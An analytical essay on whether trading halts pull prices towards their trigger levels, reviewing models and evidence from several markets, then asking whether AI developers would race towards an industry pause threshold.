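The next version of the model has a rule that closes the market for the rest of the day after a 5% fall. An investor who has borrowed to buy stock can normally sell some of it when prices drop and repay part of the loan. This is impossible once the market closes, and further bad news could wipe the investor out. The optimists therefore repay all their loans at the moment of closure and can then hold only as much stock as their own money will buy. The pessimists have to end their short sales and hold the rest, which they will do only at a price they consider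 fair. The closing price therefore depends entirely on their valuation, even though they own just a tenth of the wealth.

The investors can all foresee this, so the price starts to fall towards the pessimists' valuation well before the halt. The optimists also begin to borrow less early on, because rising volatility makes leverage riskier. Bad news now lowers the price both by reducing the expected payout and by bringing closer the moment when the optimists must give up their leverage.

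In the model, a quarter of the way through the day, volatility reaches 6% at the halt level, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without the rule. The expected payout has a volatility of 3%, so near the halt level a 1% fall in it lowers the price by about 2%. In the earlier formula for a random price, doubling volatility from 3% to 6% would raise the chance that the price falls the last 1% to the halt level within 30 minutes from 23% to 55%. This overstates the pull in the model, where volatility rises gradually and reaches 6% only at the halt level, but higher volatility alone can still make a halt more likely.

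Three quarters of the way through the day, the peak is only 4.5%, because investors would be stuck for less time. The rule adds more volatility when the pessimists own less of the wealth, because the price in normal trading is then close to the optimists' valuation and has further to fall.

The published version makes several predictions about a market that is approaching a halt:

- Volatility rises sharply, so the halt becomes more likely at an accelerating rate.
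- Returns become negatively skewed, which means that large falls become more likely than equally large rises.
- Trading activity increases.

Chen and colleagues also find support for these predictions in market data. The 2017 draft further predicts that a limit on price rises makes the price less likely to reach that limit, because the threat of closure discourages optimists from borrowing to buy. This prediction separates the model from Subrahmanyam's, because if people hurrying to trade were the main cause of the pull, upper limits should attract prices too.

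The result depends on leverage. If the optimists are rich enough to hold the whole market without borrowing, a closure does not force them to sell, and the rule can even raise prices and lower volatility. That requires a large supply of safe assets, such as government bonds, for the pessimists to hold instead of stock. According to the draft, the US supply is too small relative to the stock market for this to be the usual case.

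In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, while a Level 1 halt in the United States lasts 15 minutes. Much less can go wrong for a borrower in 15 minutes, so a Level 1 halt should pull prices less strongly than the model's halt, unless traders expect it to lead to a longer one.

### When the model favours a halt

A halt with a magnet effect can still benefit investors overall. In the 2024 version of the model, whether it makes them better or worse off depends on why they trade. Some trade to share risk. For instance, a person whose wages depend on the economy may want to pass some stock market risk to someone better able to bear it. A halt prevents such trades, and both sides lose. Other investors trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, so a halt protects them. In the model, a halt is beneficial overall when this irrational speculation matters more than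 risk sharing.

In one version of the 2017 model, the rule also makes gaps of more than 6% between the day's highest and lowest prices less common, but gaps of 4.5% to 6% more common. That trade-off could be worthwhile if very large falls force borrowers to sell to meet their lenders' demands for cash.

A halt level too close to ordinary prices loses much of this benefit. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports Chen's warning that a tight level would often amplify volatility, after only fairly modest news. Regulators could easily choose such a level by accident if they estimate how often halts would occur from years without the rule, because that estimate leaves out the extra halts the rule itself will cause.

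A market-wide halt rule can also spread a fall in one company's stock to another's. Liu and Zeng model two stocks whose businesses are unrelated, with a halt that depends on their combined price. When one stock crashes, the other can fall too, because a halt would stop investors from selling either one. Separate halts for each stock remove this link.

### Why traders might hold back

Other economists expect halts to attract buyers rather than deter investors. Greenwald and Stein (1991) argue in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* that a well-designed halt can give traders information they lack when they place ordinary orders, and so help the market absorb a large volume of orders.

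If sellers expect this to work, they have less reason to hurry. In the example above, suppose the market reopened the same afternoon with more buyers, so that being locked in cost 1% instead of 3%. Traders would then wait unless they thought a halt was more likely than not.

The prospect of a pause may also encourage buyers to trade against a falling price before the pause begins. Hautsch and Horvath (2017) argue in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* that it does so by giving them some protection against better-informed sellers.

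Large traders have another reason for restraint. In *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, Subrahmanyam (1997) models traders who have private information and whose orders are big enough to affect the chance of a halt. They trade less aggressively to avoid triggering one, which is the opposite of the magnet effect. This makes trading more expensive for small investors, whom the rule is supposed to help. Subrahmanyam finds that adding a random element to the halting rule reduces the problem, since informed traders can no longer predict the halt so well.

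The 1994 and 1997 models are compatible because they concern different traders. If one fund held all the shares in the invented example, instead of 100 separate traders, it would compare an expected cost of 0.3% for waiting with 0.5% for selling everything early, and it would wait. The 100 traders face the same costs as a group but may still rush to sell, because each assumes that the others determine the chance of a halt.

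A halt rule can even prevent a rush. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, study investors who sell today because many others may need cash tomorrow, and whoever sells first gets a better price. Like a bank run, this can start without a halt rule. A circuit breaker at the right level can contain the run. But a halt hurts people who need cash today, and regulators can't tell them apart from those who are selling early to get a better price.

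The right level therefore depends on which kind of selling is more likely. Bongaerts and colleagues favour a loose rule when many investors probably need cash now, and a tight one when a future need for cash is moderately likely and is causing a lot of early selling. But if a future need is unlikely, a rule that is too tight increases early selling, because it limits how much people can lose by selling early.

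### What the magnet effect needs

These theories imply four conditions for a strong magnet effect.

- Traders know the level. They can hurry to get ahead of a halt only if they have some idea of when it will come. A random or secret level would not remove the fear of a halt, but it would make it harder for everyone to rush at the same point.
- Being locked in is costly, compared with the cost of acting early. The ratio of these costs gave the one-in-six figure in the example. *An experimental study of circuit breakers*, which used nine laboratory markets, found that participants traded earlier when the rules included a mandatory market closure.
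- There are many small actors. Each of them can ignore the effect of their own trades on the chance of a halt, while a single large trader has reason to hold back.
- Their actions move the measured quantity. Selling lowers the index, and the index triggers the halt. Traders may also hurry before the normal close at 4:00 p.m., but their hurrying does not make 4:00 p.m. come any sooner.

The strength of the pull can depend on which quantity triggers the halt. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019), a halt triggered by volatility adds less volatility than one triggered by the price level.

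The US market-wide rule clearly meets the first and last conditions. It only partly meets the third, since some funds are large enough to move the index alone. The second is the most doubtful for a Level 1 halt, because 15 minutes is a short wait for anyone who does not urgently need cash.

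## Whether the magnet effect appears in market data

Economists have looked for a magnet effect in dozens of markets and still disagree about it. Sifat and Mohamad list 33 studies, of which 21 report the effect and 12 do not. This count is a poor guide, partly because some results are hard to classify. For example, the survey's table counts a 2019 study of Malaysian shares by Sifat and others as evidence for the effect, while its text cites their 2019 work on Malaysian shares as evidence of a mild push away from the limit. More importantly, few researchers have had a good comparison for what they observed.

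### The problem of proof

Suppose an index is one percentage point above a halt level, and its volatility over the rest of the day is 2%. By the earlier formula for a random price, the chance that it reaches the level before the close is

2 × Φ(−0.5) = 2 × 0.309 ≈ 62%.

Someone who watched 100 such afternoons would see about 62 halts even if there were no magnet effect. If the remaining volatility were 3%, the chance of a halt would rise to 74%, so a researcher who underestimated volatility by one percentage point could mistake chance for a strong magnet effect. That mistake is easy to make because volatility is usually high and changing on days when a halt is close.

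Market-wide halts are also very rare. The US rule has halted trading on five days since 1988. If the magnet effect raised the chance from 62% to 70%, even researchers who knew the 62% exactly would need about 280 independent afternoons of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers can't observe how the same trading session would have gone without the halt rule, so many instead compare moments when the price is at different distances from the level that triggers a halt. They estimate whether the next price move depends on that distance, after controlling for recent returns, volatility and liquidity. They can still mistake momentum for a magnet effect, because a price that has been falling is also closer to the level.

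A better design is difference-in-differences, in which researchers measure how trading changed in the affected shares when a rule began, then subtract the change over the same period in shares the rule did not cover. Others study large price moves that fell just short of triggering a halt, or that would have triggered one if the rule had existed. Sifat and Mohamad warn that tests based on such substitute events tend to have low statistical power. A few researchers examine orders instead of prices, since traders in a hurry may cancel offers or switch from limit orders to market orders before the price moves much.

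### Daily price limits in Asia

Much of the evidence for a magnet effect comes from Asian exchanges that limit how far each share's price can move in a day. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied the returns of 345 Taiwanese shares over five-minute intervals from January 1998 to March 1999. After controlling for the three previous returns and changing volatility, they found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit by a statistically and economically significant amount, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak.

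A second Taiwanese study with the same main title, *The magnet effect of price limits* (Hsieh, Kim and Yang, 2009), found a pull at both limits. It examined individual trades in 439 shares during 2000. As a price approached its upper limit, the next price change became significantly more likely to be a rise. Near the lower limit, a further fall became more likely.

In *An Anatomy of the Magnet Effect*, Du, Liu and Rhee (2009) found a similar pattern in Korean transactions and order books from 1998 and 1999. As a price neared its limit, investors placed more orders, a larger share of them market orders, and often repriced existing orders to trade sooner. Returns, volume and volatility also accelerated, and all these changes were stronger when the price limit was narrower. Sifat and Mohamad single this study out for trying to separate the magnet effect from ordinary intraday momentum.

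Chinese results are contradictory. *Can Price Limits Help When the Price is Falling?* reports that Shanghai share prices approached their limits faster than usual, with more intense trading and larger price changes. But near the lower limit, volume was below normal and the bid-ask spread was wider. That would fit with frightened individuals selling while other traders stayed away.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, found the opposite in trades in Shanghai and Shenzhen between 2000 and 2011. They ran 85,725 regressions, one for each day a share hit a limit after the opening. On average, each extra 0.1% that a trade moved the price towards the limit cut the odds of another move in that direction by 19% to 24%. The effect was statistically significant on nearly three quarters of the days.

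The many regressions make this evidence look stronger than it is. It mainly shows that a price change at one trade tends to reverse at the next, which also happens in ordinary trading because buyers pay the higher of the market's two prices and sellers receive the lower. A magnet effect should weaken these reversals near the limit and a cooling effect should strengthen them, but they barely changed. For shares heading to the upper limit in rising markets, the cut in the odds was 21.0% once a share had risen 5% and 22.6% once it had risen 9%.

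*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper using the same data, also reported a cooling-off effect. One author worked for the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, which applies the limits.

The Chinese studies also differ on which price limit produces a magnet effect. According to a short review in *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017), some researchers found the effect at both limits, others found it mainly at the upper limit, and one pair found it at the upper limit but a cooling-off effect at the lower.

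The leverage model predicts a pull only on the way down, so a stronger pull at upper limits does not fit it well, although the model describes market-wide halts. Fear of being locked in may not be the main cause at upper limits. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* offers another explanation, in which large speculators deliberately push shares up to the limit.

### New York in October 1997

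On October 27, 1997, the US market-wide rule stopped trading for the first time. Its levels were then drops of 350 and 550 points in the Dow instead of percentages. The Dow reached the first level at 2:36 p.m., when it was down about 4.5%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points to the second level in less than 30 minutes, which closed the market for the day.

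Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz (2004) examined orders on the NYSE. As Sifat and Mohamad describe their results, the Dow came within 6 points of its first halt level, 7,366, and in the nine minutes before it reached that level, traders cancelled an unusually large number of limit orders to buy. In this case the magnet effect seems to have come from buyers withdrawing, so a modest amount of selling would have been enough to push prices down to the halt level.

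The cancellations show traders' behaviour more directly than a falling index does, but they come from a single day. Buyers might have withdrawn during such a rapid fall even if no halt had been near.

### China's four days of circuit breakers

China's market-wide rule took effect on January 1, 2016, after a crash the previous summer in which the CSI 300, an index of large companies, lost 45% in three months. A move of 5% in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. Jian and colleagues give the timeline:

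- On Monday, January 4, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. Trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 1:33 p.m., about six minutes after it resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed.
- On Thursday, January 7, the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening. Trading resumed at about 9:57, and the fall reached 7% at 9:58.

Regulators suspended the rule from January 8. Trading on its last day had lasted about 13 minutes in total.

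Random movement alone can't plausibly explain a drop of two percentage points in about a minute. Even with volatility of 6% a day, that would be about five times the typical one-minute move. Traders may have rushed to sell before the market closed for the day, but orders that built up during the halt could also have caused the drop. In minute-by-minute data from 2015, before the rule existed, the index did not tend to continue to 7% after passing 5%. This makes the rule a more likely cause, but it doesn't distinguish a rush to sell from a backlog of orders.

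News is another possible cause. Jian and colleagues argue that no major economic shocks occurred during the four days. However, China's central bank set a noticeably weaker reference rate for the yuan on the morning of January 7, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

Jian and colleagues studied how index futures traded as the index approached the 5% level, using second-by-second prices grouped into one-minute intervals. They compared 624 minutes under the rule with 2,700 minutes from the ten trading days before it. The futures price was no more likely to fall as the index neared the level; even within one percentage point of it, the chance of a fall in the next minute was about 50%. Volatility, excluding sudden jumps, did not increase significantly either.

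The chance of a jump in CSI 300 futures in any given minute rose from 0.48% before the circuit-breaker rule to 1.60% under it. Each percentage point that the index moved towards the level that would trigger a halt raised the chance by about 1.2 percentage points. Distance from that level had no significant effect in a separate period without circuit breakers, when the index moved far enough to have triggered one. Demand for immediate trades also rose as a halt approached, while the supply of orders to meet it did not change significantly.

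This is some of the best evidence for a magnet effect in a market-wide rule, but it is fragile. The CSI 300 result depends on ten jumps, in a model with 15 explanatory variables. The average jump was only 0.21%, so a few extra ones would explain little of a 5% fall. The result was significant for only one of the other two index futures. Jian and colleagues also left out everything after each 5% halt, so they did not test the drops to 7%. One of them worked at the Shenzhen exchange's research institute, though the finding reflects poorly on the rule.

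Other researchers who studied the same episode disagreed. Sifat and Mohamad list a 2016 difference-in-differences study in which Hao found no magnet effect, and a 2020 study in which Wong and others found one. They also describe work by Wang, Xu and Zhang (2019), who found from order books that the circuit breakers failed to reduce selling pressure and seemed to create a magnet effect in individual shares.

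### The US halts of March 2020

The S&P 500 fell 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, triggering a Level 1 halt each time. Kodres observed that the falls were large and seemed to accelerate towards the halt level, which she took as a sign of a magnet effect, but she noted that a proper comparison was difficult at the time.

Trading after the halts does not suggest a strong pull towards the next level. According to an NYSE article that Kodres quotes, on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7% level for most of the rest of the day. On March 16 it later fell almost twice as far, but the index never triggered a Level 2 halt at 13%. The NYSE had an interest in defending its rule, and Nicholas Brady, who co-wrote the article, had led the commission that recommended circuit breakers.

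The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry body for stock exchanges, later published a more detailed study by its own research arm. According to the Jamaica Observer's *The World Federation of Exchanges finds circuit breakers effective*, the researchers tracked returns, volatility, spreads and the balance of orders around the halts for shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500. They found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is evidence against a magnet effect. Index membership made no significant difference to the halts' effects.

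A working group of exchanges and other market participants also reviewed the March 2020 halts for US regulators. In its 2021 report, the group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and did not find a significant magnet effect. Exchanges therefore had a part in both main reviews that cleared the rule.

Their conclusion may still be right, and it is compatible with what Kodres saw, because prices can fall quickly when buyers disappear even if sellers are not becoming more aggressive. But these halts are a poor test of either view. The first three came within minutes of the opening, at 9:34, 9:35 and 9:30 a.m., and much of each fall had happened overnight. On March 16, trading lasted about a second before the halt. The March 18 halt, at 12:56 p.m., was the only one that came late enough to give traders a whole morning to hurry or hold back.

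Chen and colleagues tested their leverage model over a longer period. According to Kim (2025), they used data on S&P 500 futures from April 2013 to December 2020. The data matched the model's three predictions about volatility, large falls and trading activity. But the S&P 500 reached the 7% level only in March 2020, so the most relevant observations come from a few days in one crisis. All three patterns might also appear in a severe fall without a halt rule.

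### Short pauses in single shares

Short pauses in individual shares happen far more often than market-wide halts, so researchers have much larger samples of them. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 volatility interruptions on two European exchanges. Sifat and Mohamad identify the exchanges as Germany's Xetra and Spain's BME and give the data period as 2011 to 2015.

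Clapham found no magnet effect. Trading activity, volatility and the aggressiveness of orders all declined gradually as prices approached the trigger, and falling prices began to recover before an interruption. The results were similar for shares with more and less high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within fractions of a second.

They were also similar whether or not the exchange disclosed its price limits. Disclosure should have made some difference if traders were responding to a known level, but traders may be able to estimate hidden limits from past trades, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of knowing the level. Also, many interruptions may follow one unusually large or mistaken order, in which case prices would tend to recover anyway.

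Sifat and Mohamad report that Abad and Pascual (2007) also found no magnet effect in Spanish shares, using data from 2001 to 2006. Those data predate much of today's high-frequency trading, so fast computers alone are unlikely to explain why Clapham found no magnet effect.

Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak (2016) studied extreme price moves in the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after single-stock limits began in 2010, using stocks the limits did not yet cover as a control group. Sifat and Mohamad report that the results fit Subrahmanyam's idea that informed traders hold back near a limit. Momentum is a less likely explanation here than in most of the Asian studies because the control stocks faced the same general market conditions.

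Studies of American single-stock pauses differ in their findings. Sifat and Mohamad count Hautsch and Horvath's study of Nasdaq shares from 2010 to 2014 as evidence of a magnet effect, although Hautsch and Horvath argue that a coming pause can also encourage buyers.

### A laboratory test

In a laboratory, researchers can run the same market with and without a halt rule. Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman (2001) used the nine experimental markets mentioned earlier to compare a rule that closed the market early, a rule that stopped trading temporarily, and uninterrupted trading.

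Participants hurried when they faced a closure, but neither rule pushed prices further from the asset's true value. The experiment supports the first part of the magnet theory, that people act early to avoid a long stop, but not the second, that their hurry distorts the price. It covered only nine small markets, so it can't show how millions of investors would behave, and its participants did not face lenders who might demand their money back.

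### Korea in 2025 and 2026

South Korea has recently had an unusual number of trading halts. Trading stops for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the country's main share index, stays down 8% for one minute. A milder measure called a sidecar usually comes first. It temporarily restricts program trading (automated orders for many shares at once) after a 5% move in KOSPI 200 futures. The halt on June 26 was the fifth of 2026 and the eleventh ever (Herald Business, *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone*, 2026). The seventh of the year came on July 13 (Financial News, 2026), and two more followed on July 28 and 29. The KOSPI and the smaller KOSDAQ market both halted again on October 15 (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026).

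These halts have renewed doubts about the sidecar. In *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, Lee (2026) reports that industry officials said prices had often kept falling after a sidecar until they triggered a circuit breaker. The debate continued in September, when Im (2026) asked in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* whether the measure was still effective.

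But a sidecar that fails to stop a fall has not necessarily made it worse. By July 30, the KOSPI had triggered 43 sidecars during the year, so most did not lead to a circuit breaker. On June 26, the circuit breaker came at 12:10 p.m., 58 minutes after the sidecar at 11:12 a.m. In China, the market fell from one level to the next much faster.

Higher volatility alone could also explain the sudden rise in halts, even if traders responded to the halt level no differently than before. If a share index moves at random with a volatility of 2% a day, a halt set at an 8% fall within the day will trigger about once in 16,000 trading days. If volatility doubles to 4%, the same halt will trigger about once in 22 trading days.

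Kim (2025) tested the Korean rule more directly, using index futures. As a market approached its halt level, volatility rose and falls and jumps became more likely. These patterns were stronger in the KOSDAQ, and Kim suggests that lower market quality and more trading by informed investors may explain this. The results fit a magnet effect, but tests based on distance from the halt level can't fully separate that effect from the momentum of a crash.

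### Why the results conflict

The main studies examine very different rules, and traders may have to wait much longer under one than under another.

| Study | Type of rule | How long traders could be stuck | Pattern near the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, Taiwan | Daily price limit | Until the next day or later | Pull at the upper limit, weak at the lower |
| Du, Liu and Rhee, Korea | Daily price limit | Until the next day or later | Pull in orders, trading and prices |
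| Wan and colleagues, China | Daily price limit | Until the next day or later | Cooling off, on a doubtful measure |
| Goldstein and Kavajecz, New York | Market-wide halt | Half an hour at the first level | Buyers withdrew |
| Jian and colleagues, China | Market-wide halt | 15 minutes, with closure for the day 2 points further on | More jumps, but no stronger trend |
| World Federation of Exchanges, United States | Market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Holding back |
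| Brogaard and Roshak, United States | Single-stock limits | Minutes | Holding back |
| Clapham, Europe | Volatility interruption | Minutes | Trading slowed down |

The length of the stop seems to matter most. With a daily price limit, a seller at the lower limit may find no buyer until the next day. European volatility interruptions last only minutes, so traders have little reason to accept a worse price to avoid them. The laboratory experiment supports this, since the threat of closure made participants trade early.

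The distance between levels may also matter. China's levels were two percentage points apart, so anyone who failed to sell soon after the first halt risked being stuck for the day. In the US, Levels 1 and 2 are six percentage points apart, and Level 2 stops trading for only 15 minutes. The Korean finding that narrower price limits produce a stronger magnet effect supports this explanation, though nobody has tested the spacing of market-wide levels on its own.

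The magnet effect also seems to depend on who is trading. In Taiwan, researchers found the effect when uninformed individuals dominated trading, but no significant effect when institutions did. This fits the theories, in which small traders rush to trade and large ones hold back.

Sifat and Mohamad find weaker evidence of a magnet effect in futures markets than in share markets. Futures traders can often buy a close substitute, so they have less to fear from a closed market. In US Treasury bond futures, Arak and Cook (1997) even found a slight tendency for prices to reverse near the limit after a large overnight move.

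Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Of the 33 studies in the survey, 12 use only daily data, which can't show what traders did in the minutes before a price reached its limit. Researchers also measure different things, and Jian and colleagues found a magnet effect only when they tested for jumps. Finally, a sample that contains only days when a price reached its limit will always show prices moving toward it.

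### How strong the evidence is

Traders sometimes act early because a halt is near. The Korean order data and the laboratory experiment are the most convincing evidence of this, and the cancelled orders of October 1997 are consistent with it. The effect is most likely under daily price limits in markets with many individual investors, and under rules that can close the market for a long time. There is much less reason to expect a strong effect from a pause of a few minutes. Two studies of such pauses, one with the best comparison and the other with the largest sample of actual pauses, both found traders slowing down.

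The evidence on market-wide halts is too thin to establish whether they have a magnet effect. China's experience in January 2016 suggests one, but its rule combined a short first halt with a second threshold, close to the first, that ended trading for the day. Most other exchanges would not copy that design. The US halts of March 2020 are weak evidence against a magnet effect, though exchanges took part in both of the main reviews and three of the halts came too soon after the opening to reveal much. No one has reliably estimated how many halts happened only because traders knew the threshold.

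## Whether AI developers would speed up before a pause threshold

Nobody has measured a magnet effect in AI development. No threshold has ever stopped the whole industry, so researchers have nothing like the minutes before a trading halt to study. The claim that developers would race to the threshold is an inference from markets, and it rests on five premises:

- Developers know where the threshold is and how far they are from it.
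- A pause would cost them a lot, or would fix their rank among competitors while it lasts.
- They can improve their position by hurrying before it starts.
- They can't agree with their rivals not to hurry.
- Their hurrying makes the pause come sooner.

Without the last premise, developers might still rush, as shoppers do before a tax rise, but the threshold would not act as a magnet.

### Three ways to hurry

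Companies may stock up before a rule takes effect. The clearest case in AI comes from US export controls, which limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. In October 2023, before the 2024 deliveries were due, the US government extended the controls to the main chip they had ordered. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, because they expected controls on that too. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from such memory in the first half of 2024.

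Sales of chipmaking machines followed a similar pattern. At ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced ones, China's share of machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when a Dutch licensing rule took effect. ASML attributed much of the rise to older Chinese orders that it could fill because other customers had postponed theirs, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed. Demand for AI chips was also growing quickly everywhere. Still, these cases suggest that AI companies will spend billions to get ahead of a restriction. The buyers were more like traders hurrying before the normal 4:00 p.m. close. Their purchases don't show a magnet effect, because the restrictions depended on government decisions rather than a preset level of purchases.

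A developer may also keep its models just below a threshold while it gathers chips and improves its algorithms, then move quickly once it is free to continue. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to computing power. A rule based only on finished models would miss much of this preparation.

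Finally, a developer may try to cross the threshold first, so that it is ahead when everyone has to stop. This is the closest of the three behaviours to the magnet effect, because crossing the threshold triggers the pause.

### Who has to stop

A developer benefits from crossing the pause threshold first only under some rules. If one developer's crossing freezes every company at its current level, for example, the leader keeps its lead over its rivals for as long as the freeze lasts. A leading developer might therefore welcome the freeze, unlike a trader who hurries because a halt would stop him from trading.

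That difference matters because there are few leading developers. In markets, a trader large enough to trigger a halt has a reason to hold back, as in Subrahmanyam's 1997 model. A large developer can also foresee that speeding up would bring the pause forward, but if it expects to be ahead by then, an earlier pause gives it no reason to hold back.

Developers have less incentive to speed up before the threshold if the rule is a ceiling, which lets companies below the threshold continue until they reach it. Rivals then catch up during the pause, and the leader loses its advantage.

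The incentive to speed up reverses if only the company that crosses the threshold has to stop. A developer with a one-month lead that stops for three months while its rival continues ends up two months behind. It therefore has reason to hold back, in the market sense, by staying just below the threshold or avoiding tests that would show it had crossed.

A legal waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes falls between these cases, because every developer would wait the same length of time after finishing a model. If one company finishes a month before another, its wait also ends a month earlier, so the order doesn't change. The rule may give developers a mild reason to finish models sooner so that the wait starts earlier, but it doesn't stop rivals from catching up.

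Current pause commitments apply only to the company that makes them, and even under OpenAI's proposed shared thresholds, each developer would have to qualify separately. An industry-wide freeze that one company could trigger is the rule most likely to start a race. No such rule exists yet, but governments could adopt one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when anyone in a jurisdiction develops AI above a specified capability level, and a general freeze would be one way to do that.

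### What a month's lead is worth

Whether speeding up pays off depends on how long the freeze lasts, as a hypothetical example shows. Developers A and B are equally advanced, and both must freeze development once either crosses a threshold. If one is a month ahead when the freeze begins, it takes $200 million of business from the other each month of the freeze. Gaining that one-month lead costs $400 million, mostly in computing power that the developer could have sold to customers.

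If the freeze lasts three months, the lead is worth 3 × $200 million = $600 million, so a developer that rushes alone makes $200 million after costs. If it lasts two weeks, the lead is worth about $100 million and the developer loses $300 million. The developer breaks even if the freeze lasts two months.

But B can do the same calculation. The table lists each developer's gain or loss from a three-month freeze, in millions of dollars, with A's result first.

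| | B keeps its normal pace | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its normal pace | 0, 0 | −600, +200 |
| A rushes | +200, −600 | −400, −400 |

A does better by rushing whatever B does. If B keeps its normal pace, A makes $200 million instead of nothing, and if B rushes, A loses $400 million instead of $600 million. The same is true for B, so both rush. They spend $800 million between them, the freeze begins a month earlier, and neither is ahead when it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had rushed. With a two-week freeze, neither has a reason to rush, even if the other does.

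The result depends on the assumptions. If the leader's extra business came from new customers instead of from B, B would lose nothing by staying behind and would not rush in response to A. Under a ceiling, B would close the gap in about a month, so A would earn about $200 million from its lead, half of what the lead cost.

Doubt about whether the freeze will happen also weakens the incentive to rush. If a three-month freeze would make the lead worth $600 million, rushing pays off its $400 million cost only when the chance of a freeze is above two thirds. The AI pause commitments so far have no fixed length, which may strengthen the incentive. If a freeze is equally likely to last one month or six, it lasts three and a half months on average, and the lead is worth an average of $700 million.

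### How the premises hold up

Developers have only a rough idea of where the thresholds are. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed one. This makes it hard for developers to time a last-minute speed-up. They might instead hurry for months, because a developer that can't tell how close it is must start early or not at all. A continuous measure such as perplexity would show more clearly how close a model is to a threshold, which would help regulators but also make it easier for developers to race towards it.

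The pauses of 2026 also appear to delay overall progress very little. Lifland estimates that postponing a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept its 14-day waiting period throughout the coming acceleration of AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's November essay, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delays to ruin the company, although the shares had fallen the week before and other news may have contributed to the rise.

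A delay that barely affects the field can still leave a company behind its competitors. Parekh also reports Amodei's remark that six weeks is a lot in such a close race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal labs competing for a commercial prize. In the model, the race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and takes 18 months at full speed. A one-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 35%, and a one-year lead raises it to 55%.

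Gan inferred these odds rather than measuring them, by assuming that racing labs would put half their computing power into research and working out how valuable a lead must be to justify that. If labs race for other reasons, such as prestige or a belief that they are more careful than their rivals, the commercial value of a lead could be much smaller.

The height of the threshold may matter as much as the length of the lead. Progress accelerates in Gan's model, so a one-month lead becomes a larger gap in ability later on. Its formulas imply that a lab one month behind trails by about 2% of the total distance when the leader is six months in, but by about 25% when the leader finishes. An industry-wide freeze at a high threshold would lock in a much larger gap than a freeze at a low one. This suggests that high thresholds would give developers a stronger incentive to speed up, though nobody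 has tested the idea.

Developers can speed up before a threshold, but it is difficult. In Gan's model, to finish one month earlier, a lab must raise research from 50% of its computing power to about 60% for the whole period, mostly by taking computing power away from customers. A lab that started rushing when the threshold was already close would need a larger shift because it would have less time. Cutting back on safety tests would be a quicker way to gain a few weeks.

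Rivals would find it hard to agree not to rush. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but called it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In his September essay, he added that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed that month, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the accord, because each would still gain as much from speeding up.

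AI developers have shown some willingness to coordinate, however. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it helps establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Developers have less to fear from slowing down if they expect others to slow down too.

Developers who hurried would usually bring the pause closer, since a capability threshold is based on the results of their own work. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a partial exception, since speed gained by hiring people and buying chips does not necessarily count towards it.

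### What models of AI races predict

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the team that finishes first determines whether the outcome is safe. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that dropping a few precautions would put it ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that a race would leave less time for alignment research and draw resources away from it.

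Later models give more hopeful results about the effect of information on rivals. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at a fixed speed until each stops for good, and the risk of a disaster that would ruin both never falls as they go further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they stop by a definite level, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they learn of a stop only after a delay, each would rather stop second, and they go further. If the delay is very long, neither may ever stop. If the firms trust each other too little, they always race until a disaster happens.

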